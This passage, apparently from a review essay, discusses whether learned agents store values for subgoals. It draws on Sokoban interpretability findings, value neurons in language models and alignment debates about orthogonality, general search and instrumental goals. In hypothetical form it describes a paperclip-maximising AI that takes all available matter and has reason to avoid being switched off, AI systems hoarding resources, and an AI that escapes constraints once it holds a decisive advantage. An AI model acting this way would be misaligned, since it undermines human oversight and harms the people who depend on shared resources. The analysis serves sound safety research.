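The examples suggest that the network searches from both ends, but they don't show how. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found much of the mechanism in the weights of a similar network trained on 10×10 boards. Its activations form grids, called *channels*, with one number for each square of the board. Many channels stand for a direction. A high number for a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right when it is on that square.

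Small sets of weights called *kernels* calculate the activation for each square from the activations of its neighbours. If a box is to reach a target by a push to the right, it must first be on the square to the left of the target. One kernel in effect implements this rule by spreading activation from the target to that square, and each repetition extends the path back another square. This is a limited form of goal regression, since it tracks only the position of the box, while other parts of the network handle other requirements. Similar kernels extend paths forwards from the boxes, and the forward and backward paths can meet.

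Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels spread these numbers back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it. If two good paths remain, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger path is left.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested which channels mattered by erasing what each channel carried over from one step to the next. Doing this to the 59 channels that represent paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 reduced the share by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%. The researchers also found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks they had trained separately.

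The network therefore learned part of a model, since the kernels encode how each push changes a box's position. It applies this partial model from both ends of the path, which makes it a good example of learned planning that includes backward steps, but not of pure goal regression.

### Why small levels are no contradiction

Both Sokoban agents have a fixed set of weights, yet they play a game for which Mao and colleagues found no network of constant breadth. These results are consistent because the theory covers levels of every size with any number of boxes. With the walls and targets fixed, the agent and four boxes can be arranged on an eight-by-eight board in at most about 38 million ways. A fixed network can be large enough for small boards and still fail on larger ones, and these agents don't solve every small level.

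Recurrence gives these networks extra depth. Taufeeque and colleagues report that their agent's success rate rises by 4.7% if it processes the first position ten times before moving. But running the same layers for longer doesn't increase breadth, which is the problem in Sokoban when many boxes block one another.

Taufeeque and colleagues also got their agent to solve a level measuring 40 by 40 squares by making the path-extending kernels 1.4 times as strong. Without this change, activation faded too much along the longer paths. The result shows that the mechanism can work over much greater distances than in training, though not that the agent could handle many interacting boxes.

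### Plans in language models

A language model can do extra computation by writing out its reasoning, and it can keep a plan in that text. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to decide when to write a new plan while playing Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. The model first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by a larger model, then improved through reinforcement learning.

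Before each action, the model could write a new plan or keep its existing one. In earlier tests without extra training, a larger Llama model had done better when it planned at intervals than when it never planned or planned before every action. Paglieri and colleagues attribute part of the harm from frequent planning to instability, since a model that keeps changing its plan may switch back and forth between subgoals. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model could also follow plans written by people, and with their help it collected diamonds, which it could not do alone.

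A written plan is easy to inspect and replace, and it can disappear at the end of a game without leaving a value in the weights. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model derived the plan backwards from its goal, or what else the model computed while writing it.

Research on how language models work internally has not produced an account as complete as the one for the Sokoban network. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that detailed explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, are based on the effects of changes within particular prompts. The kernels in the Sokoban network, by contrast, are part of its weights and apply to every level.

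### Values in the Sokoban network

A network that builds plans may still store values. Taufeeque and colleagues think the numbers in the path channels resemble a *Q function*, which gives the long-run value of taking a particular action in a particular state. Targets produce positive numbers and obstacles negative, and the network uses these numbers to choose between paths.

The path channels only partly resemble a Q function. The agent loses 0.1 points with each move in Sokoban, so a true Q function would give a lower value to the start of a longer path. The numbers in the path channels don't reflect this penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter path because the two ends of that path meet sooner, and that path then suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent take the longer path by interfering with this process.

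They conclude that the network is an example of what Hubinger and colleagues warned about, a learned system that itself searches for ways to satisfy an objective. They also say its learned value function differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each move. This doesn't mean that the network stores the worth of subgoals, since a square on the way to a target gets a high number only when a path in the current level goes through it. In another level, the same square may get a negative number or none. These numbers are closer to the estimates that HSP computes and discards than to a lasting value for having a key.

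The tendency to start paths at targets does last. The agent always had to put boxes on targets, so its goal is built into the weights. Researchers therefore can't give it the opposite goal and see which subgoals it drops, as they could with a goal-conditioned policy.

The network also has an output, used in training, that predicts future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this output mostly counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network derives this prediction from its plan and doesn't use the prediction to make the plan.

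### Value neurons in language models

Language models carry information about how likely they are to answer correctly. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) define the value of an unfinished answer as the probability that the model will end up with a correct one. They trained probes to predict this value from the model's activations, then removed most of the probes' inputs and found that fewer than 1% of the units in a layer were enough for the prediction. They call these units *value neurons*.

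The predictions were fairly weak before the models started answering. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, value neurons scored an average of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for one model it did better than the value neurons on both sets, so the probes may partly detect signs that a question is hard at that stage. By the end of the answer, the scores were mostly above 0.8.

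Xu and colleagues switched off the top 1% of value neurons in individual layers of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Across the four layers they tested, this reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Switching off the same number of random units left accuracy at 74.6%. Switching off the value neurons in one layer hardly changed the model's accuracy on questions that only require recalling facts.

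They present this as preliminary evidence. The units they switched off may include some with unusually large activations, and removing those could damage the model's reasoning for reasons unrelated to value. Another network might also use units in the same places for something else. The drop in accuracy shows that the units are important, but it doesn't establish that the model compares values when it chooses what to write.

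Even if it does, this kind of value differs from a stored value for a subgoal, because the probability of a correct answer depends on the question and on what the model has written so far. Xu and colleagues also found units they call *dopamine neurons*, whose activations track changes in that probability. In their examples, one such unit peaks when the model finds a decisive step and dips when it makes a logical mistake. A stored value for factorising an equation would stay high whenever the model factorised something, whether or not it helped. Changing the question halfway through an answer would be a better test, because a computed estimate should change with the question.

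### Why leaving out the value network settles little

Many training methods use a separate value network, which predicts reward and helps to adjust the policy. Others do without one, for instance by comparing each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question. A policy trained without a value network can still contain values, because the policy itself can learn to predict how well things are going if that prediction helps it.

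Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning that also encourages some randomness, the best policy satisfies

log π(a | s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / τ

where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, Q(s, a) is the worth of that action, V(s) is the worth of the state, and τ controls how random the policy is. The better an action is than its alternatives, the more often the policy takes it.

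Suppose the delivery robot is in A without the key, and the door to C is locked. It can take the key, which is worth about 0.59 in the earlier example, or go back to B, which is worth about 0.48. If τ is 0.1, a policy that follows the formula takes the key about three times as often as it goes back. It would do the same if both actions were worth 10 more, so nobody could recover the values from the robot's choices alone. A network could also have learned to take the key three times out of four in this situation without computing any values, so it doesn't have to represent the values in the formula to follow the policy.

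Values can also guide training even if the finished policy does not store them. In *Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies*, Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2023) trained a policy to find its way through a maze without rewards or a value network. They first trained a model to predict the previous state from the current state and the last action, and used it to generate routes backwards from the goal. A standard algorithm then calculated each position's distance from the goal, and the policy learned to imitate only moves that reduced this distance. The finished policy may not store a number for any position. It reached a single goal from about 90% of the positions in the maze.

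Paglieri and colleagues describe something similar for their language model. In their theory, the benefit of a new plan is the difference between two values, but the model doesn't explicitly calculate this difference when deciding whether to plan. It just learns to plan when planning tends to help.

### An experiment that could separate them

To test directly for stored worth in the delivery problem, researchers could train two networks on the same deliveries, one with a separate value network and one without. The destination would vary and the door would sometimes be open, so the networks could learn when the key was useless. The researchers would then look in each policy for activity that predicts the value of the current state, and compare that activity before and after the robot takes the key. In each case below, the robot is in A and the parcel is in B.

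| Situation | Computed estimate | Stored worth for the key |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel wanted in C, door locked | Rises from 0.59 to 0.66 | Rises |
| Parcel wanted in C, door open | Stays at 0.73 | Rises |
| Parcel wanted in A | Stays at 0.73 | Rises |

A probe wouldn't be enough to show that the network stores a subgoal's value. The probe might compute the value from the positions of the objects, or just detect that the robot is holding the key. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan. Their attempts to change the agent's own movements succeeded 53% of the time when they altered the channels they had identified, compared with 21% when they used a probe.

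The researchers would therefore also have to change the suspected value without changing the network's information about the key, the door and the destination. If the policy uses a stored value for the key, increasing it should make the robot fetch the key even when the door is open, and accept longer detours as the value rises. If the policy only follows a rule such as "fetch any key in sight", there may be no such value to change. If changing the value doesn't affect the robot's choices, the network may contain a prediction that it doesn't use to decide where to go, as seems to have happened in the coin game described earlier. If the policy trained without a value network also accepts longer detours as its value for the key increases, it must have acquired that value without such a network.

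## Arguments over whether capable learned agents need stored subgoal values

An experiment like the one just described could show what a single network stores. Alignment researchers have argued about the wider question of whether much more capable agents would need to store subgoal values, mainly on grounds of efficiency. They disagree about how much computation stored values would save and whether training would find another way to save it.

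### One more goal at the end of the chain

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. One objection is that an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be much better at getting them than one that wants them for something else. If so, the most capable agents would all value resources as ends, and a planner that treated them only as means couldn't compete.

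Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* answers this with an imagined AI whose only goal, U<sub>0</sub>, is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI breaks this goal into smaller and smaller subgoals: get matter under its control (W<sub>1</sub>), explore the universe to find matter (W<sub>2</sub>), build interstellar probes (W<sub>3</sub>). By W<sub>20</sub>, the subgoal is to lay rails for a cart of titanium. The AI must achieve each subgoal without obstructing the goals above it. W<sub>1</sub> therefore excludes ways of controlling matter that would stop the AI from making paperclips with it, and includes only those that lead to a high expected number of paperclips, written E[U<sub>0</sub> | W<sub>1</sub>].

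An AI that only wanted to hoard resources would have to explore, build probes and lay rails without letting one step ruin another, just as an AI that wanted paperclips would. Most of the difficulty lies in this shared work, such as designing a probe. Arbital concludes that the paperclip goal adds little more than one extra target to a chain that any competent agent already has to manage.

Goal regression shows this in the delivery problem. Suppose the goal changes from "parcel in C" to "customer has signed for the parcel", and the customer will sign once the parcel is in C. The plan gains an eighth action, and everything the planner derived for the first seven still applies. A robot that wanted the key for its own sake would begin as the delivery plan does, by moving to A and taking the key, so it wouldn't get the key any sooner.

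The planner doesn't need to check every detail against the final goal. Arbital accepts that an efficient planner can lay rails without thinking much about what the titanium is for. This is safe only while the planner's options are fairly limited. If it could build an independent superintelligence that only wants to lay rails, it has to consider the distant consequences.

Some final goals might impose conditions at every step. Arbital gives the example of an AI that promotes wellbeing and so must ensure that none of its own computations are sentient. Arbital argues that if such checks added 5% to the resources needed for planning, the AI should accept the increase, because a more efficient subagent that hoarded resources and never gave them back would be worse than useless.

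The 5% is hypothetical, and goal regression theory suggests the true figure could be much lower or much higher. The planner can ignore the extra condition if no action threatens it, but the regression width rises by one if the planner has to protect the condition throughout. With 100 facts, that increase makes the bound that Mao and colleagues proved 100 times larger. This is a worst case, but it shows that the figure depends on how often the final goal conflicts with the details of the plan.

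Arbital's argument also compares two agents that both plan. It shows that a capable planner doesn't have to value resources for their own sake, but it doesn't compare a planner with an agent that has learned which states are worth reaching and hardly plans at all. Arbital points out that the best chess programs aren't collections of competing urges, such as an urge to protect the queen whatever happens. But chess programs commonly score positions with a function that persists from game to game and counts a queen as an advantage. This does little harm, because the search can override the score when it finds that giving up the queen wins, and because the goal is the same in every game.

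### Search that accepts any goal

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth) gives a reason to expect that training would produce planners. A general-purpose search takes any goal from a broad range and returns a plan for it, and it can use the same procedure on its own subgoals. For example, to find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can first search for a route to Sacramento. The General Problem Solver (GPS) also handles its subgoals this way.

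Wentworth describes a way of planning that uses a tight constraint to rule out most plans at once. In the example, someone planning a trip to buy groceries has plenty of shops to choose from but few free hours, so they choose a time first and then a shop near wherever they will be. Generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which is how many people picture search, would take far too much computation. Choosing the time first would also be sensible when planning a meeting or a holiday, so Wentworth argues that useful heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal.

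The planners described earlier support this, with one qualification. HSP's method works for any goal, but its estimates apply only to the current one. Similarly, straight-line distance is a useful guide to most places on a map, but the program needs the destination to calculate it.

An agent can also save solutions to common subproblems. Wentworth thinks this mostly speeds up the search and doesn't steer it. In a comment on the post, Lucius Bushnaq objected that a saved solution is also a heuristic, because the agent again replaces a hard problem with a related one it finds easier. Whether a saved solution steers the agent seems to depend on what the agent checks before using it. PLANEX can skip steps that the present state has made unnecessary, whereas the HTN method without a check on the door sends the robot for the key whatever state the door is in.

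Wentworth's main reason for expecting training to produce a search of this kind is that training favours compact solutions. The fewer parameters a solution needs, the more ways there are to set the others, and the more likely training is to find it. One search procedure that works for many goals, including its own subgoals, is more compact than a separate routine for each. Thane Ruthenis added that agents often face situations for which they can't have memorised a response, which directly favours general methods.

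Ivan Vendrov doubted the argument from compactness, arguing that the usual training methods favour small weights, which isn't the same as favouring a short description. Vendrov added that if most parameters were free, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance fell sharply after a factor of about two. Bushnaq replied that a solution that left half of the directions in parameter space free could still be very easy to find, and that these directions needn't correspond to individual parameters that could be deleted. After reading the post, Vendrov still expected search in trained systems more than before.

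The blog post *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes between being able to design an AI for any goal and having an AI that can switch goals while it runs. Planning algorithms can easily switch goals if they keep the model of the world, the planner and the reward separate. Training on a single goal doesn't directly reward that separation, and could instead build the goal into the weights, as SING does. Wentworth answers that even a system that always has the same final goal has to pursue many different subgoals, so it benefits from a search that can target any of them.

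### The cost of looking ahead

These arguments depend on the agent having enough computation to plan, and planning gets harder with distance and uncertainty. An agent with four possible actions at each step has to compare 4<sup>7</sup> = 16,384 sequences to look seven steps ahead. If each action has two possible outcomes, there are 8<sup>7</sup>, or about 2.1 million, possible histories. An agent with a stored value for every state only has to consider the eight possible results of its next step.

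*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), which presents a computational model of the brain's goal system, argues that reasoning back from an active goal to an action is more tractable than projecting every alternative forwards. But reasoning backwards relies on a model of the agent's actions, which a trained agent has to learn. If each step of its model is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a seven-step plan will work about 70% of the time and a fifty-step plan only about 8%. Real tasks also contain subgoals that interfere with one another. Even in planning competitions, where the operators are exact, Chen and colleagues found that handling goals one at a time produced valid plans only about half the time.

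An agent can limit the damage by planning again after each action, since a mistake about step 40 often doesn't affect step 1. It can also combine the two approaches by planning a few steps ahead and using stored values for what comes after. Suppose the delivery robot learned to value the key while making deliveries through a locked door, and now plans three actions ahead. If the door is open from the start, the robot finds the three-action delivery and doesn't take the key. If the door opens when the robot is already in A, the delivery is four actions away, so the robot has to rely on its stored values and may take the key.

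In this design, stored values matter only for consequences that the agent doesn't foresee, so an agent that looks further ahead should make fewer mistakes of this kind. Arbital similarly argues that a system that plans as well as a person should notice the obvious difference between acquiring resources to make paperclips and acquiring them whether or not they can be used for paperclips.

The design of language models may be another obstacle to learning search. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that information in a transformer passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning can follow one another. A layer can't call itself, so a model that needs the same procedure at several stages has to learn a separate copy for each, which makes recursive search harder to learn. A transformer may instead rely on many heuristics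 and do nothing that counts as search. The limit applies to a single pass, though, and a model that writes out its reasoning can use many passes.

Even an agent that searches may depend on stored shortcuts. If it can compare only ten plans, most of its skill lies in whatever proposes those ten. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to propose only plans that include fetching the key. Even if it compared those plans perfectly against its current goal, it would still fetch the key when it didn't need it. It would do this out of a bad planning habit, without valuing the key.

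### Goals that crystallize

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused. In Ngo's view, people start with some early values and develop strategies for achieving them. These strategies become entrenched, and people develop further strategies to serve them. Ngo compares this to evolution. The genes for chlorophyll are so important to plants that they hardly ever change, and many other genes have evolved to work with them. The chlorophyll genes persist because they came early and replacing them now would break too much that depends on them, though they might look like a terminal goal and the other genes like means of passing them on.

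If goals work like this, they differ in how much power they have over other goals and how easily they can be replaced, but no sharp line separates ends from means. Ngo also thinks an agent can't create a goal without making it terminal to some extent, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture.

Learned value functions could produce this effect. In the account of habits, for example, fetching the key acquires a high value of its own after many deliveries. If the robot uses the same kind of number for the goals it was built to pursue, we can't tell means from ends by looking at the numbers.

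The symbolic planners are counterexamples to the claim that every new goal becomes partly terminal. GPS creates subgoals in every run and discards them all. Ngo could answer that GPS works on small problems with hand-written operators, but would then have to explain why larger problems would require an agent to keep its subgoals as goals. Early solutions can shape later ones even if the subgoals are discarded. STRIPS builds longer macro-operators out of shorter ones, so a route it found early may survive as know-how in everything it learns afterwards.

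People don't always fit the pattern either. Many do a job for years without coming to love it, and some love an activity the first time they try it. Means and ends also still differ in practice. People usually drop a means once they learn that it no longer serves its end, as in Yudkowsky's example of the trip for chocolate.

A learned value also doesn't have to be the same in every context. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* proposes that the brain's effective value function changes substantially between choosing a goal and pursuing it. If so, a means could be valuable during the pursuit and lose that value afterwards. A designer could also have the system record where each learned value came from. Hinrichs and Forbus's program does something like this by keeping the link between irrigation and food. Such a record would help people find values that had lost their purpose, but the agent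 wouldn't necessarily use it.

### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

Wentworth's account of heuristics has its own difficulty. The same heuristics work for many goals partly because of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to need the same things, such as money or time. These are bottlenecks in many plans, so it makes sense to consider them early. In an online discussion around the time of the 2022 post, Wentworth suggested that such widely useful subgoals could be heuristics that depend on the environment rather than the goal.

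Wentworth meant this to help explain how search could be both general and efficient. But an agent that prefers more money whatever its current goal is has stored the value of a subgoal. This is also the kind of subgoal that matters most for safety, since alignment researchers worry far more about AI systems that gather resources and influence than about ones that collect keys.

The difficulty depends on what exactly the agent keeps. It could keep any of the following:

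- *A planning priority.* The agent checks early whether a plan is affordable. Like the criticalities in ABSTRIPS, this affects the order in which it considers things, but gives it no reason to seek money that the plan doesn't need.
- *A saved method.* The agent knows how to raise money and uses the method when a plan requires it.
- *A standing value.* The agent treats states in which it has more money as better, whatever it is trying to do.

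Wentworth's argument depends only on the first two, and only the standing value is stored worth in the sense that causes concern. Still, a standing value is easy to learn and often useful. Suppose the delivery robot is in A, the parcel is in B and the door to C is locked. The parcel has to go to C on 80% of days and to A on the rest. Averaged over these two goals, the value of the robot's state is about 0.62 without the key and 0.67 with it. If the robot doesn't know today's destination yet, it is right to use this average, and taking the key is sensible. It would be a mistake to keep using the average after learning that the parcel has to go to A, because the value is then 0.73 with or without the key.

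Hubinger and colleagues argued that building a proxy into an agent through training is most useful when the proxy's link to the objective is stable. The link between resources and success is among the most stable, so an agent that stored a value for resources would save computation on almost every task and rarely be wrong.

This also makes the stored value hard to detect. Researchers can change the parcel's destination and see whether the robot drops the key, because the key is useless for some destinations. But an agent that derives its subgoals afresh will still seek money after most changes of goal, because it needs money for the new goal too. To distinguish it from an agent with a stored value, researchers would need cases in which more resources don't help, for instance because the agent already has enough or has finished its task.

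Whether a system derives its subgoals or stores values for them matters for a proposal called *retargeting the search*, in which researchers would find where a trained system represents its final goal and replace that goal with a better one. If the system derives all its subgoals from its final goal, they should change with it. But a stored value for resources would remain, and the system would still act on it while pursuing the new goal.

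### Instrumental goals as constraints

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) suggests that instrumental goals could offer a route to safer AI. Its example is someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. They don't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, but if they have to go out for cocoa powder first, they want the oven and the eggs to be intact when they return. Getting the cocoa powder therefore comes with implicit constraints against making the other subgoals harder.

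In a restaurant the constraints are broader. A chef who cares only about the restaurant's success doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so the chef avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools that might be needed, and puts the eggs back where the others will look for them. Because every dish needs clean plates and counter space, the chef has a reason to keep them available to everyone, whereas a chef whose only goal was one cake might seize them all.

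This behaviour resembles *corrigibility*, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an AI needs a terminal goal at all. It could treat even its highest goals as instrumental and avoid obstructing the subgoals that are useful for most purposes. People with many different goals could then live alongside it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest working out the implicit constraints mathematically, and training systems to solve shared problems alongside many copies of themselves or other systems.

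The planners described earlier place constraints of this kind on their subgoals. Regression rejects an action that deletes a condition the rest of the plan needs. NONLIN's goal structure records that the robot has to keep the key until it unlocks the door. After that, the robot could throw the key away, even if somebody else needed it. Both planners derive their constraints from the final goal, and without "parcel in C" they would have none. An AI without a terminal goal would have to get its constraints elsewhere, presumably from learned knowledge of what is generally worth preserving. That knowledge would again be a form of stored value, although its purpose would be to stop the AI from using up resources that others need.

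Several comments on the post raise related problems. One reader predicted that such an AI would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost anything, and saw no reason it would respect agents with other goals. Wentworth replied that the AI would do this only where doing so didn't interfere with other subgoals of a wide variety of final goals, and that it would leave what it built available for others to use.

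The same reader described two ways to keep an agent from doing damage while it pursues a subgoal. The agent can check its actions against the final goal, if it has one, or it can restrict itself to local and reversible changes. The reader expected fixed restrictions to be either too easy to get around or so strict that the agent could hardly do anything, unless it could ask a person for help in doubtful cases. Wentworth didn't expect hard restrictions in practice, and preferred to think of something like property rights, which most agents would have reason to define in similar ways.

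Another commenter points out that a restaurant sometimes has to close for renovation, which stops every chef from cooking. Good plans often make things worse for a while. In the Sussman anomaly, a planner that has put the red block on the green one must take it off before it can put the green block on the blue one. An agent can justify such a step by what comes later, but a general rule against obstructing other subgoals would count against the step.

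The restaurant example also assumes everybody is working towards the same end. One reader recalled begging friends to turn off loud music in the woods at night for the sake of the squirrels and pigeons. The friends thought nobody was near enough to disturb. Another reader observed that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. An AI might protect what most agents find useful and still ruin things that only some of them need.

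Conflict is an even harder case, because in war or law enforcement one side often succeeds by obstructing the other's subgoals, so an AI can't respect both. Another objection is that the argument fails once an agent has a decisive advantage, because nobody else's goals can then constrain it. This is right if the AI cooperates only because it needs to. Wentworth and Lorell want the constraints to be part of the AI's own goals, so they could survive a shift in power, but somebody would still have to find a training method that instills them.

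### A harmful goal at the top

Deriving subgoals afresh makes a planner safer only if its final goal is a good one, because the subgoals serve whatever that goal is. The paperclip AI has no stored value for matter. It works out each time that matter can become paperclips, so it takes all it can get. It would drop this subgoal if matter stopped being useful, but that may never happen if its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it would make fewer paperclips if it were.

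Marklund and colleagues show how an AI that learns what people want from their choices can also treat means as part of the final goal. Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method of reward learning assumes that people choosing between two short sequences of events pick the one with more reward in it. But people also consider what each sequence will lead to. With unlimited data, if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states together, the method learns the long-run value of each state and treats it as reward.

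In the delivery problem, a person watching the robot in A would rather see it take the key than go back without it, because the door is locked. The method would therefore assign reward to standing in A with the key, as if that were good in itself. A planner could derive every subgoal afresh from this learned reward and still treat the key as an end. Longer sequences reduce the problem, but the method still learns a mixture of reward and value, and the three-state example showed that even a slight mixture can lead to the worst possible result.

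The final goal may also change. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that very strange minds are possible. But it argues against expecting an AI that reflects on and repeatedly improves itself to remain bound to a thin terminal goal that emerged in training. If that is right, an AI that derives its subgoals afresh would adjust them whenever its final goal changed, and people who had checked the original goal would have to check the new one too.
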